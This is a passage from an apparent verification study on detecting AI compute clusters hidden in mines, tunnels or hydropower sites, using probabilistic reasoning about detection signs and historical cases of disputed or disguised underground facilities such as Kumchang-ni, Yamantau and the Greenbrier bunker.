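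Cooling equipment gives a rougher estimate of the same thing. Epoch AI counts the fans, measures their diameter and calculates how much heat they can remove. According to 404 Media, the true cooling capacity can be anywhere from half to twice the estimate, depending on fan speed. A plant estimated at 150 MW might remove anywhere from 75 to 300 MW of heat. That is precise enough to cast doubt on a supposed metro depot, which would need far less cooling, but not to detect a cluster at a deep mine that already cools the air for its workers. A site cooled by river or lake water may have no cooling towers, so the checker also has to look for water intakes and outfalls.

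Fiber links are one of the weakest signs. Modern mines use them to run machines remotely, and metros use them for signals and cameras. From outside, a cable that carries a mine's control data looks the same as one that serves a data center. A site without a large fiber link could still hide a data center, because a cluster that trains a model without other clusters may need little outside communication.

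Clean, dry, lined halls in a mine would suggest another purpose, because mining crews normally leave the rock bare or spray it with concrete, while computers need filtered air, level floors and protection from dripping water. The same halls would prove nothing at a civil-defense shelter or a physics laboratory, such as the one at Jinping. Only someone inside can see the halls, although equipment orders and contractors' records might show that they exist.

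### What the data center classifier found

Joshua Clymer's classifier, released in 2025, found every data center above 10 MW in its sample but missed the four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten give the capacities of those four as 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW. One of the smallest was a university cluster.

The result for small sites is uncertain because there were only four. A program that could find 40 percent of such sites would miss all four about 13 percent of the time (0.6⁴). But a limit near 10 MW makes physical sense, because large arrays of cooling towers are economical only above about 5 to 10 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten note that designs for 1 MW use air-cooled chillers, which look like the equipment on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets.

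The result is weak evidence about buried sites because the limit depends on equipment outside a building, and an underground cluster might have only a portal, some vents and a water outfall on the surface. Lefdal uses 80 MW, eight times the limit, but its heat exchangers are underground and its entrance blends into the rock, so a program that had learned to recognize buildings with cooling towers could easily miss it.

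The likelihood ratio also depends on how often a program wrongly flags other buildings, so a test that only measures whether it finds every large data center is incomplete. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW worldwide, which is probably too low. If a program examined a million other large buildings and wrongly flagged one in a thousand, it would produce 1,000 false alarms, about as many as there are real sites. A fairer test for cover projects would use pictures of mine entrances and tunnel portals, including some that lead to data centers.

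### What should happen after the opening

A working site produces evidence every day, so the signs from this stage are usually the strongest. Missing ore or traffic can expose a sham mine or tunnel, but not a real one that also has extra halls for a data center.

A steady 150 MW flowing into a river hydropower station for months would be hard to explain, because the station needs far less for construction and only a little for pumps and lights when the turbines stop. A pumped storage station regularly takes in power, so the checker has to compare what goes in with what comes out. If a station takes in 10 GWh a day, it should return 7.6 GWh. A 150 MW cluster would use 3.6 GWh of that, leaving 4.0 GWh and lowering the station's apparent efficiency from 76 to 40 percent.

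A cluster beside working turbines might also use their power before it reached the grid. The sign would then be a station delivering too little power for the amount of water passing through it, rather than power flowing in. The smaller cluster would take half the output of a 300 MW station but only about 1 percent of Baihetan's, which an outsider could not distinguish from ordinary errors in measuring the river's flow.

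Heat is a useful sign because it is hard to avoid. In December 2025, SatVu (2025), which sells thermal images, published a 3.5-meter-resolution image of a large bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, showing heat from the cooling systems and substations. But that equipment was on the surface, and at an underground site the only warm spots might be a few vents or the cooling water outlet.

Satellites can detect large amounts of warm water. Teague and colleagues cite a study that tracked the plume from a 5,900 MW nuclear plant in South Korea for up to 100 kilometers. A plant that size releases about 12,000 MW of heat, roughly 80 times as much as the smaller cluster. Freely available Landsat-8 thermal images have a resolution of only 100 meters, and clouds often block the view. SatVu's newer HotSat-2 satellite has a much finer resolution, but Teague and colleagues point out that it uses an infrared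 band unsuited to measuring absolute sea temperatures.

Measuring water temperature would help more at sites where less water flows. Adding 150 MW of heat would warm a stream carrying 10 cubic meters a second by about 3.6 degrees Celsius, but would warm the 330 cubic meters a second that pass through Snowy 2.0 at full output by only 0.1 degrees. Normal water temperatures at a large hydropower scheme therefore do not rule out a cluster.

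Sound can also be ambiguous. Teague and colleagues note that transformers hum at twice the mains frequency, 100 or 120 hertz, but so does much other electrical equipment. Happer and colleagues similarly note that the sound of an exhaust fan is of little value until someone locates the fan. A cluster of fans and transformers far from the declared machine hall would be worth asking about.

Security is the hardest of these signs to interpret. Explosives need guards during construction, and governments protect dams, power stations and gold mines after they open. Adding guards as the workers leave would be stranger, as would keeping part of a metro closed for years. Even then, the state might be hiding something other than a data center.

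### How several signs add up

Suppose that one project in 1,000 hides a cluster, and that a checker finds three signs that are 10, 5 and 4 times more likely in a project that hides one than in a project that doesn't. The odds start at 1 to 999. If the signs are independent, they multiply the odds by 10 × 5 × 4 = 200, so the odds become 200 to 999. The probability of a hidden cluster therefore rises from 0.1 percent to about 1 percent after the first sign, about 5 percent after the second and about 17 percent (200/1,199) after the third.

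Counts make the same result easier to picture. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 projects hide clusters, and that the three signs appear at 50, 50 and 80 percent of the sites with clusters and at 5, 10 and 20 percent of the others. All three would appear at 20 of the 100 clusters and at about 100 of the 99,900 other projects. A checker who visited all 120 sites would find 20 clusters, which makes the visits worthwhile, and asking questions would take even less effort. But if a government publicly accused all 120 projects, about 100 of the accusations would be false.

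The probability that a project hides a cluster depends as much on how common such projects are as on the signs. The same three signs give a probability of 2 percent if one project in 10,000 hides a cluster, and 67 percent if one in 100 does. No agreement is in force yet, so there is no record of violations from which to estimate the actual share.

A checker who looks for enough signs can also find three by chance. If each of the 14 signs in the table appeared independently at 10 percent of genuine projects, about one genuine project in six would show at least three. The calculation therefore has to include the signs the checker looked for but did not find. In the example above, the third sign appears at 80 percent of clusters and 20 percent of other projects, so its absence would divide the odds of a cluster by four.

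The weakest part of the example is its assumption that the signs are independent. Ordinary military secrecy could explain missing permits, an unexplained hall and lasting security together. If the second and third signs always accompany the first, they add no evidence, and the probability stays at 1 percent.

For a less extreme and more realistic case, suppose that 1,000 of the 100,000 projects hide an ordinary military facility, such as an ammunition store, and that these projects show the three signs as often as projects that hide clusters do.

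| Type of project | Number | Number showing all three signs |
|---|---|---|
| Hides a cluster | 100 | 20 |
| Hides an ordinary military secret | 1,000 | 200 |
| Hides nothing | 98,900 | 99 |

Of the 319 projects with all three signs, 20 hide a cluster, or about 6 percent, while 69 percent hide something of any kind. The checker would be right to suspect a secret, but the secret probably wouldn't be a cluster. Any guarded excavation carries this risk of misidentification, including Kumchang-ni in North Korea, where US analysts misread the signs.

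This mistake is easy to make because each sign on its own still looks almost as strong as before. The three signs are 9.2, 4.8 and 3.9 times as likely at a cluster as at the other projects. Multiplying those ratios treats the signs as independent, but the military sites tend to show all three together, so the resulting probability of about 15 percent is more than twice the correct figure.

The checker now needs a sign that an ammunition store would not share, such as a steady power draw of 150 MW, because more evidence of secrecy would not help much here. Suppose sensors near the power line would detect such a draw at 80 percent of clusters, because some are not yet running, and at 4 percent of all other projects. Detecting it would raise the probability that the project hides a cluster from 6 to 57 percent, and not detecting it would lower that probability to about 1.4 percent.

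## Disputed excavations in North Korea, Libya and Russia

In the late 1990s, US officials were trying to learn why three governments were digging inside mountains. They suspected a nuclear reactor at Kumchang-ni in North Korea, a chemical weapons plant at Tarhunah in Libya, and a wartime command post or secret factory at Yamantau in Russia. Officials in all three countries said at some point that the work had a civil purpose. Americans later walked through the North Korean tunnels, but most of the public evidence about the other two sites comes from satellite pictures, purchase records and official statements.

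### Kumchang-ni and the case for a reactor

Kumchang-ni, also spelled Geumchang-ri, is in the hills of northwestern North Korea. Satellite pictures showed crews building tunnels and pipelines there in 1989, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's page *Geumchang-ri Underground Facility*.

The dispute became public on August 17, 1998, with a New York Times report quoted in *North Korea's Underground Construction* (Quinones, 1998). Unnamed officials told the newspaper that thousands of workers were burrowing into a mountainside, and that intelligence analysts believed North Korea intended to build a reactor there, along with a reprocessing center to separate plutonium from the used fuel. Building a new reactor of the type North Korea used to make plutonium would have broken the Agreed Framework, its 1994 deal with the United States.

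*Kumchangni*, a page by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), cites South Korean reports and puts the excavation at 400,000 cubic meters, enough for a 200 MW reactor. That is almost nine-tenths of the volume in the 150 MW example. FAS does not explain where the figure came from. NTI mentions vast amounts of excavated soil, so someone may have estimated the volume from the spoil heaps. If they did not allow for rock taking up more space once broken, the hole was closer to 320,000 cubic meters.

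North Korean officials first said the site was for storing food, and they wanted $300 million to let Americans see it. Tunnels of 400,000 cubic meters would hold about 300,000 tons of grain if filled to the roof. A country close to famine had little use for such a large store, though its army might have wanted a wartime reserve. Food storage also did not explain the dams and pipelines.

In October 1998, Kim Deog-ryong, an opposition lawmaker in South Korea, claimed that reactors and a reprocessing plant at Kumchang-ni would start up in 2002 or 2003. He said North Korea would soon have enough plutonium for eight to ten nuclear weapons a year. He cited a water-storage dam, electric wiring and the presence of elite engineers as proof.

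These signs were much weaker than Kim thought. A reactor needs cooling water, but people also build dams for irrigation and hydropower. The South Korean reports mention a 3,000-volt wire around an artificial lake, which sounds more like an electrified fence than a power supply. Delivering 10 MW at 3,000 volts would take about 1,900 amperes, so engineers normally use a much higher voltage for a large site.

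The builders were a better clue, because the military construction crew that had built the Yongbyon nuclear complex was also working at Kumchang-ni, according to NTI. But army engineers build many things, and experience at a nuclear site would be useful for any large project with tunnels and pumps.

### Quinones's argument for a visit

Quinones, a former North Korea desk officer at the US State Department, had visited the country thirteen times. In October 1998, he argued that digging into mountains was normal there because military leaders remembered American bombing during the Korean War. Many factories and most military installations were underground. Workers were tunneling for gold at Unsan, and others were building a hall inside a mountain at the Myohyang-san resort to hold gifts to Kim Jong Il.

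He had also heard loud explosions inside a mountain next to Yongbyon while living there in 1995 and 1996. He concluded that crews were blasting shelters for anti-aircraft guns, ammunition and soldiers, because new gun sites and apartments for military families were going up nearby. That was a sensible guess, but he never saw inside the mountain.

His examples lower the probability that any one North Korean tunnel is nuclear, but they do not explain the dams or the construction crew at Kumchang-ni.

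Part of Quinones's evidence concerned the wrong place. The New York Times put the site 25 miles northeast of Yongbyon, an area he had flown over by helicopter in 1997 without seeing anything unusual, but Kumchang-ni is northwest of Yongbyon.

Quinones also blamed the story on a leak by someone in US intelligence who wanted a tougher policy toward North Korea. He offered no direct evidence, and a leaker's motive would not make the pictures wrong. But his practical advice was sound. He wrote that satellite pictures need human interpretation, that the best solution was to visit the site, and that it would be time to worry if North Korea refused.

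### The visits of May 1999 and May 2000

North Korea agreed to a visit on March 16, 1999, after accepting food aid instead of cash. Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Reassured on Suspect Site as Perry Visits North Korea* (1999) reports that the United States announced 400,000 tons of food on May 17, officially in response to a United Nations appeal. According to NTI, North Korea received 600,000 tons of food after the inspection, worth about $300 million, the amount it had first demanded in cash.

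Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Verdict on North Korean Facility* (1999) reprints the State Department's report on the visit. The agreement let the Americans measure and videotape all underground areas of the main complex and photograph certain surface buildings. They could conduct the visit "in the manner the US deemed necessary" and return in May 2000.

The fourteen-member team, which included technical experts, reached the site on May 20. After a local official gave them a tour, they spent two days underground and crossed the tunnels several times, following a plan made in consultation with the North Koreans. They saw no sign that anyone was hiding part of the complex. The report does not mention drilling or any other way of looking behind the walls, so its findings cover only the tunnels the team could enter.

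The Americans found a large tunnel complex, almost fully excavated but mostly bare rock, with no sign that anyone had installed equipment there. On the surface they saw unfinished dams, an electrical substation and utility buildings. The State Department concluded that the site did not violate the Agreed Framework "at present."

The empty tunnels were weak evidence about North Korea's plans, because a future reactor site and a future food store would both have been empty at that stage of construction. James Rubin, the State Department's spokesman, said on May 28 that the builders were not far enough along for anyone to expect equipment other than construction machinery.

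The shape of the tunnels was more informative. According to FAS, the US government found them unsuitable for a plutonium production reactor, especially the graphite type at Yongbyon, and not well designed for reprocessing. If North Korea had been digging for a reactor, the nearly finished excavation should have had room for one. But the government added that a site that large could support a nuclear facility in the future if substantially modified.

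North Korea's state news agency called the site "nothing but an empty tunnel" and said the visit had embarrassed the United States. Because the tunnel was empty, the food storage story also remained unproven. The US report gives no purpose for the tunnels.

The agreement allowed more visits, and a second US team went in May 2000, partly to examine whether the tunnels had any commercial use. *State Department Release on Visit to North Korean Facility* (2000) describes unhampered access to an unfinished site that had not changed in a year. Work may have stopped because the site had lost its purpose once outsiders were watching it, or because North Korea was short of money.

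### Later claims about the area

NTI also reports a North Korean defector's claim that the tunnels vented fumes from an underground uranium mill about 30 kilometers away. This is hard to believe because a duct that long and 3.5 meters wide would take up nearly 300,000 cubic meters, and the inspectors reported nothing like it. The claim also passed through a Chinese report and a Korean translation before it was published.

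*North Korean Probable High Explosive Test Sites* (Albright and Faragasso, February 2026) makes a more substantial claim, identifying a probable test site one kilometer from the tunnels. Weapons designers use such sites to test the explosives that compress a bomb's nuclear core. Satellite images show a bunker with earth banks on three sides, next to a pad with craters 5 to 7.8 meters wide. Part of the bunker's roof was removed in early 2025, and Albright and Faragasso think the site may no longer be operational.

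Several officials from the region had told Albright and Faragasso's institute that a test site existed at Kumchang-ni, but not exactly where. The two researchers searched around the known tunnels and found a candidate one kilometer away. The short distance is less of a coincidence than it seems, because they were looking close to the tunnels. Another group, Strategic Sentinel, had earlier identified the same place as a missile launch site. Albright and Faragasso argue that the layout fits explosives testing better, and the officials' accounts support them.

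This discovery does not show that the Americans missed a reactor. Albright and Faragasso warn against confusing the test site with the tunnels, which they too describe as empty when the Americans inspected them. The earliest picture they cite is from 2010, ten years after the second visit. If they are right about the test site, the area had a role in nuclear weapons work, which makes a military purpose for the tunnels somewhat more likely. An explosives store or a shelter would fit this evidence as well as a reactor would.

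### The Tarhunah tunnels

According to a US estimate, Libya began digging around 1992 near Tarhunah, about 60 kilometers southeast of Tripoli. *Libya's Pursuit of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Sinai, 1997) describes three tunnels, each 450 feet (137 meters) long, under 100 feet of sandstone and several feet of reinforced concrete. If each tunnel was 15 meters wide and 10 meters high, a generous guess, their combined volume was about 62,000 cubic meters, one-seventh of the volume in the 150 MW example.

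Sinai also describes a labyrinth of tunnels extending over six square miles. Three short tunnels would occupy a tiny part of that area, so either there were many more tunnels or the figure included the land around them. Sinai was an analyst at the Library of Congress working from published sources, many of them newspaper stories based on intelligence leaks, so such details are less certain than they sound.

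In February 1996, CIA director John Deutch accused Libya of building the world's largest underground chemical weapons plant at Tarhunah. Libya said the site was used to train workers for the Great Man-Made River, a huge project to carry water from beneath the southern desert to coastal cities. Its answer comes from a State Department account quoted in *Tarhuna CW Facility* (2007), an Arms Control Wonk blog post by the arms control scholar Jeffrey Lewis.

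The river project was real and needed many workers, but its builders laid the pipes mostly in open trenches, so they had little reason to train inside a mountain. Sinai reports that Libya also called Tarhunah a petrochemical complex at one time, and at another said the tunnels were part of the river project itself. A government might build any of these, but each explanation became harder to believe as Libya changed its account.

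US officials had good reason to distrust Libya. They had already accused it of making chemical weapons at Rabta, southwest of Tripoli, where Libya said it was making medicines. Lewis notes that they were right and that the plant produced 23 tons of mustard gas. Libya closed Rabta in 1990 after the United States exposed it, so an underground replacement would have made sense.

Libya's purchases were stronger evidence. Sinai says that in early 1994 British authorities discovered that Jowfe, a Libyan state company, had ordered two chemical production plants through a Malaysian subsidiary of a British firm. The order included pinacolyl alcohol, a key ingredient of the nerve agent soman. Libya also bought a Swiss air-purification system and chemical reactors lined with Teflon to resist corrosion.

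Libya bought 60-ton boring machines from the German company Westfalia-Becorit through a Thai middleman. The German government ordered the company to stop supplying spare parts, but Libya found parts in Asia. The purchase is evidence only that Libya was tunneling, which nobody disputed.

The chemical orders are strong evidence that Libya wanted to make nerve agents, but weaker evidence of what Tarhunah was for, because Jowfe was buying for a program that already had a plant at Rabta. Sinai treats the purchases as confirmation of the tunnels' purpose without showing that the equipment was meant for Tarhunah.

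### The halt at Tarhunah and Libya's declaration

General Patrick Hughes, the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, told Congress there was clear evidence that Libya was building and equipping a chemical weapons plant at Tarhunah. Asked whether the United States would let the plant open, Defense Secretary William Perry said no and refused to rule out force. Some people thought Perry was hinting at nuclear weapons, and he later had to say he would never recommend using one against such a target.

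By late 1996, reports about the site contradicted each other. Anthony Cordesman, a defense analyst, said that work had stopped, and a Western diplomat in Cairo reported little security nearby. Others suspected that Libya was moving equipment at night. In February 1997, Israeli military intelligence sources said that work had resumed and that Libya was installing production equipment. American and Israeli sources thought the plant might be ready by the end of the year.

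In December 1997 the State Department announced that construction had stopped but maintained that Libya had intended to make chemical weapons there. NTI's *Libya Chemical Facilities* reports few signs of activity after the late 1990s.

Libya renounced its chemical weapons in December 2003 and joined the Chemical Weapons Convention soon afterward. It declared one inactive production plant, at Rabta, and two storage sites. It did not declare Tarhunah or Sebha, an underground site in the south where, according to Sinai, Libya had finished a plant in 1992 and was reportedly producing nerve gas.

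Donald Mahley, a US ambassador who worked on Libya's disarmament, said the country had imported equipment for a second plant but never took it out of its shipping crates. If that was the equipment meant for Tarhunah, the 1997 Israeli report was wrong. Lewis suggests the equipment may instead have been for a second production line at Rabta.

Lewis calls Tarhunah "perhaps" a false alarm, and the caution is justified. The Chemical Weapons Convention defines a production facility as equipment and any building that houses it, so Libya may not have had to declare a tunnel that never held equipment. Libya's declaration was also not fully honest, since it left out chemical weapons that the new government declared after Muammar Gaddafi fell in 2011.

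Sinai reports that the project fell behind schedule because Western governments had disrupted Libya's purchases. If so, the plant may be missing from the declaration because the campaign against it succeeded. Whether the accusation counts as a false alarm depends on what was alleged. The claim that Libya had a plant was probably wrong, but the claim that it wanted one may well have been right.

### The river project as a suspect

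The Great Man-Made River also drew suspicion. IRC (2011), a Dutch organization that works on water supply, cites a 1997 New York Times report that the project had "some clandestine military purpose." In April 2011, during the war in Libya, the Guardian reported that Gaddafi was hiding armored vehicles from NATO aircraft in the irrigation tunnels. IRC treats both stories as rumors.

The project's water output is the best evidence against the broader claim. The project cost about $33 billion and delivered 6.5 million cubic meters of water a day to Tripoli, Benghazi and other cities, and pipes full of water could not have stored tanks. A dry section could still have held vehicles or weapons, so the water does not rule out a small military use alongside the civil one.

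Even if the 2011 report was true, it would be weak evidence of why Libya built the pipes, because an army under air attack will hide in whatever is available. A better test in 1997 would have been whether any part of the system was larger than its water flow required or led somewhere that needed no water. Engineers could have checked that from the published routes and flow rates, much as they can for a hydropower scheme.

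### Yamantau and the mining explanation

Yamantau is a mountain in the southern Urals, near the closed town of Mezhgorye. Lewis's *The Mineshaft Gap* dates the start of excavation there to 1978. Jamestown Foundation's *No Answers on Russian Urals Complex* reports that by April 1996 a railroad, a highway and thousands of workers served the site. US officials had been watching it for more than ten years without learning what it was for.

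Estimates of its size differ widely. Curt Weldon, a Republican congressman who had campaigned on the issue, told the House of Representatives in September 1997 that it was as big as Washington, D.C. Washington covers about 160 square kilometers of land, so halls of that area with ceilings only 5 meters high would have a volume of about 800 million cubic meters, more than 30 times the volume of rock removed for the underground works at Baihetan.

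General Eugene Habiger, who commanded US nuclear forces, gave a more believable estimate of "millions of square feet." Two million square feet is about 186,000 square meters, slightly less than the hall floor area in the 1 GW example. Neither estimate came from anyone known to have been inside.

Weldon's speech in the Congressional Record (1997) is the most detailed of these accounts of what Russian officials said. According to Weldon, the general in charge of the project called it ore mining in 1991 and a place for storing food and shelter in 1992. He said a regional intelligence officer called it a state secret in 1993 and 1994. There is fairly good support for the claim that Russian officials gave the mining explanation, but not for its exact wording, because Weldon was relaying other people's statements in a speech critical of Russia.

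The refusals are better documented because Weldon received some of them himself. In May 1997, he asked four senior Russians about Yamantau, including the ministers of atomic energy and natural resources. All four said they knew of the project but could not discuss it, although a natural resources minister would normally be able to describe a mine. They told him to ask President Yeltsin. He wrote to Yeltsin in July and had received no answer by the time of the speech.

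Habiger says in the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD News Briefing* (1997) that a senior officer in Russia's rocket forces gave him a different explanation, calling the site a national crisis control center that had nothing to do with the military. Habiger was not certain which general had told him this, but said he tended not to discount it. Russia's rocket forces had also denied building anything in the Urals. But Lewis quotes an interview published in March 1998 in which Habiger said of the Russians, "We don't have a clue as to what they're doing there."

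Wikipedia's *Mount Yamantau* also lists a store for Russian treasures and a bunker for leaders among the official explanations for the site. It quotes the Russian Defense Ministry's 1996 refusal to tell foreign media about facilities built to strengthen the country's security. The refusal suggests that the site has a security purpose, but a bunker for civilian leaders would also serve one.

A government bunker is the most likely explanation. It would account for the stored food, the secrecy and the crisis center, and the Soviet Union had built others. The Jamestown Foundation's *U.S. Government Puzzled but Not Worried About Russian Bunkers* describes press reports of a CIA document that listed Yamantau alongside a command post at Kosvinsky, another mountain in the Urals. In Kozaryn's *Russians Still Digging Bunkers*, a Pentagon spokesman says Russia's underground construction was meant to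 protect its leaders, but he does not mention Yamantau by name.

The US government was more curious than alarmed. It believed the complex was defense-related but broke no arms treaty, so it had no right to demand a visit like the one it obtained in North Korea. Its main leverage was American aid for dismantling Russian nuclear weapons, which could continue only if the White House certified that Russia was not undertaking excessive military projects.

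Outsiders still do not know the layout, the finished size or what equipment Russia installed, if any. Lewis says the site now appears abandoned, but his only source for this is the 1998 interview, which cannot show its present condition. Ukrainska Pravda (2022) reports that journalists investigating Russian bunkers believe there is one in the mountain, which is roughly what American specialists guessed in 1996.

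### What the outcomes can settle

The visits to Kumchang-ni showed that North Korea had no reactor in the tunnels in May 1999 or May 2000. Finding the tunnels empty could not show what the builders had intended in 1989, or what they would have done if nobody had visited. Evidence of intent had to come from the tunnels' shape, which counted against a reactor but was consistent with many other uses.

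Inspectors would learn less from a cavern's shape if they suspected an AI cluster. A reactor needs a suitable chamber and heavy shielding, whereas racks of computers fit into almost any broad, dry hall. Inspectors who found 400,000 cubic meters of bare caverns could not call them unsuitable the way the Americans did at Kumchang-ni. Their findings would also go out of date quickly, since Lefdal's operators can have a new data hall ready in about a year, the gap between the two American visits.

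A halt in construction is even harder to interpret. Libya may have stopped at Tarhunah because it could not get equipment, because it feared an attack, or because the project was never what the Americans thought. Libya's contracts and drawings, along with interviews with the people who ordered the crated equipment, might show which explanation is right, but looking at the unfinished tunnels would not settle it.

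The purpose of the Yamantau excavation has never been publicly confirmed. Russia's changing answers and refusals are good evidence that it had something to hide, and the mining explanation was probably false. But as in the earlier probability example, secrecy alone is not evidence of what is hidden. If a state gave the same answers under an AI agreement, an inspection would be justified, though inspectors would still most likely find a bunker rather than a data center.

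## Cover stories later shown to be false

Outsiders still cannot check Russia's explanations of Yamantau against what is inside the mountain, but they can check the explanations given for four other Cold War sites. The US government hid a bunker for Congress under a hotel, and Canada gave its cabinet bunker the name of an army signals station. North Korea said a tunnel under the border was a coal mine, and the Soviet Union made plutonium at an enterprise named for mining and chemistry. One of these explanations failed immediately, and another lasted more than 30 years.

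### The bunker under the Greenbrier

The Greenbrier is a luxury hotel in White Sulphur Springs, West Virginia, about four hours' drive from Washington. In 1957 it announced a new wing with guest rooms and a large exhibition hall. Under the wing, contractors built a two-level shelter with 153 rooms and an area of 112,000 square feet (about 10,400 square meters). According to HistoryNet, the government paid the railway that owned the hotel about $14 million to cover the cost. The railway already hauled freight for the military.

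The announced project was real. KUNC's *The Secret Bunker Congress Never Used* (2011) quotes the hotel's historian, Robert Conte, as saying that thousands of people walked in and out of the bunker without knowing it. They were visiting the exhibition hall, which hosted trade shows but in a war would have become office space for congressional staff.

Many local people were suspicious within weeks. Smithsonian magazine's *The Town That Kept Its Nuclear Bunker a Secret for Three Decades* reports that they noticed the enormous hole, the guards, and deliveries of 110 urinals and huge steel doors. Conte, who arrived in 1978, wondered why a three-story building had taken three years to build. (The same article puts the bunker 720 feet underground, which must be a mistake, because the hotel's tour guide gives the depth as 30 feet.)

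In PBS's *Interview with Paul Fritz Bugas*, Bugas, who ran the site for the government from 1970, says the amount of concrete was probably the most noticeable sign. HistoryNet puts the amount at 50,000 tons. That is about 19,000 cubic meters, enough to cover the bunker's floor area almost 2 meters deep and far more than an ordinary hotel wing would need.

Most people wrongly thought the rumored shelter was for the president, which helped the hotel conceal it. When the Charleston Gazette, a West Virginia newspaper, asked the hotel in 1959 about a bomb shelter for the president, a hotel vice president could truthfully reply that he knew nothing about one. Inspectors could make the same mistake by asking only about the use they suspect, so it would be safer to ask what every hall is for.

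After construction, 12 to 15 government employees maintained the bunker while posing as staff of Forsythe Associates, a company that provided audiovisual services to the hotel. Bugas says they spent 15 to 20 percent of their time on that work, which made the cover harder to disprove.

Insiders revealed the secret to Ted Gup, an investigative reporter, who went to the hotel in early 1992 after receiving an anonymous tip. He told HistoryNet that his sources worked in national security and would not have talked if they had thought the bunker was still useful. He found more evidence there, including a high-speed shredder in a supposed television repair shop, according to American Heritage's *Mr. Smith Goes Underground*.

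The Washington Times published the first story on May 29, 1992, and Gup's article appeared in the Washington Post two days later. The Los Angeles Times' *Congress Has Cold-War Era Hidden Bunker* reports that congressional leaders confirmed the bunker's existence the day the first story ran. The explanation had lasted about 33 years. The collapse of the Soviet Union had also weakened it by giving insiders less reason to stay silent.

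The bunker was much smaller than the 150 MW example. If each level was 5 meters high, it had a volume of about 52,000 cubic meters, or 12 percent of the example's. Its power needs were smaller still, since any one of its three 675 kW generators could run the whole site. At Koopmanschap and Barten's ratio of 1 MW per 1,000 H100-equivalents, one generator could power fewer than 700 H100-equivalents. The bunker's two chillers could remove about 1.2 MW of heat, and the example would need more than 120 times as much cooling.

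### The Diefenbunker and the story of the toilets

Canada's main emergency headquarters was a four-level bunker at Carp, Ontario, about 30 kilometers west of Ottawa, that could shelter 535 people for 30 days. The museum that now occupies it dates its construction to an 18-month period between 1959 and 1961. The bunker is nicknamed the Diefenbunker after John Diefenbaker, the prime minister who commissioned it.

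Diefenbaker told Parliament in August 1958 that Canada would develop an emergency system of government, so the general plan was public. The army called the Carp site the Experimental Army Signals Establishment. Dave's Cold War Canada, a website by Dave Peters, a former official responsible for the civil side of Canada's government bunkers, describes the name as deliberate disinformation.

The name was partly true, however, because the site also housed signals equipment. University of Toronto's *1961-1966* notes that this included transmitters, receivers and encryption equipment. An automatic message system that started there in 1964 handled about 9,000 messages a day.

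In the popular account of how the bunker was exposed, a journalist flew over the construction site and counted 78 toilets waiting to be installed. According to Mysteries of Canada, the building was supposedly for 150 men. That would mean one toilet for every two men, compared with one for every seven people at the bunker's true capacity of 535. The number of toilets would therefore be a good way to distinguish the cover story from the truth.

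But the journalist, Brimmell, mentioned neither a flight nor toilets when he recalled the story in *The Scoop* in 2009. He said his editor at the Toronto Telegram sent him to Carp, where he found a fence topped with barbed wire. He then interviewed people in town, who were "very conscious of what was happening."

The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Diefenbunker, Canada's Cold War Museum* includes the flight but not the toilets. Today I Found Out's *That Time Toilets Gave Away a Cold War Secret* includes both and says Brimmell hired a helicopter. Brimmell spoke only briefly, 48 years later, so he may have left things out, but in his own account he credited local witnesses. Even in the popular version, he saw equipment in a yard rather than purchase records.

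The cover lasted about two years, until the Telegram published his story in 1961. Diefenbaker was furious and tried to get him fired. But according to Peters, the bunker's purpose remained officially secret until Pierre Trudeau, a later prime minister, visited in March 1976 and then told the House of Commons about it. A government can keep up an official explanation for 15 years after a newspaper disproves it, so the other parties to an agreement could not wait for an admission before acting.

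The bunker is 154 feet on each side and 75 feet deep. Its volume is about 50,000 cubic meters, or 11 percent of the volume in the 150 MW example. The available accounts do not include its wartime power needs. As a museum, it had an electricity bill of about $3,500 a month, which would mean an average load of about 50 kW at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.

### A coal mine in granite

North Korea dug several tunnels under the demilitarized zone between it and South Korea, apparently to send troops south in a surprise attack. South Korea found the third in 1978, near Panmunjom. Korean War Educator says it was 1,635 meters long and 73 meters below the surface, and extended 435 meters south of the border.

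A North Korean defector, Kim Pu-song, started the search by describing the tunnel, but South Korean troops needed several years to find it. A geologist from the drilling teams, quoted by the U.S. Army, says the exact spot was hard to find because the area looked different from the south.

The tunnel's discovery was partly luck. On June 10, 1978, an explosion in the tunnel disturbed an old borehole. The National Interest's *North Korea's Most Lethal Weapon Isn't Nuclear Weapons (It's Underground Tunnels)* says a jet of water burst through the borehole's cover. Korean War Educator dates the discovery to October 17, which may be when the South Koreans reached the tunnel or announced it.

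North Korea first denied responsibility for a tunnel, then said it was for coal mining. *Underground movement*, in the Southeast Missourian, reports that the builders had covered the walls with charcoal, so they seem to have prepared this explanation in advance. But North Korea gave it only after the tunnel was discovered, so it did not help hide the digging.

The geology contradicted the coal-mining explanation. According to The National Interest, the tunnel ran through granite. Granite forms from molten rock, so there is no reason to look there for coal, which forms from plants buried in layers of sediment. A geology presentation from Missouri S&T supports the granite account by describing the region's bedrock as metamorphic rock with large bodies of granite, though it does not describe the tunnel site specifically.

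The tunnel's route was at least as hard to explain. It ran under a hostile border toward Seoul, which would have been a strange place to mine even in a coalfield. South Korean officials also pointed out digging marks that they said showed the work had gone from north to south.

The tunnel was about 2 meters wide and 2 meters high, with a volume of about 6,700 cubic meters, or 1.5 percent of the 150 MW example's. It had no known need for a large power supply. The case is more useful as an example of an easy test. An inspector who doubts a mining explanation can take a sample from the wall or the spoil heap, and the host cannot change the local geology. But the test would only expose a sham mine, and would miss an undeclared cluster in the halls of a real limestone mine because the sample would still be limestone.

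### The plutonium plant at Krasnoyarsk-26

The largest of the four sites is inside a mountain in Siberia. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Mining and Chemical Combine (GKhK)*, the Soviet Union established the enterprise in 1953 in the closed city of Krasnoyarsk-26, now Zheleznogorsk. Its underground works included a reprocessing plant and three reactors for making plutonium.

The enterprise's name was misleading but not wholly false, since separating plutonium is chemical work. It was also more of a label than a cover story. Ordinary foreigners could not visit the city, so nobody had to show them a working mine.

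US intelligence began to understand the Soviet plutonium program long before the public did. *Somewhere in Siberia*, a CIA history by Lowenhaupt, describes a September 1958 conference in Geneva where Soviet delegates announced that they had started a nuclear power station "somewhere in Siberia." American intelligence officers had prepared to gather information there and began investigating at once. Lowenhaupt says the announcement became the key to understanding how the Soviet Union made plutonium for weapons.

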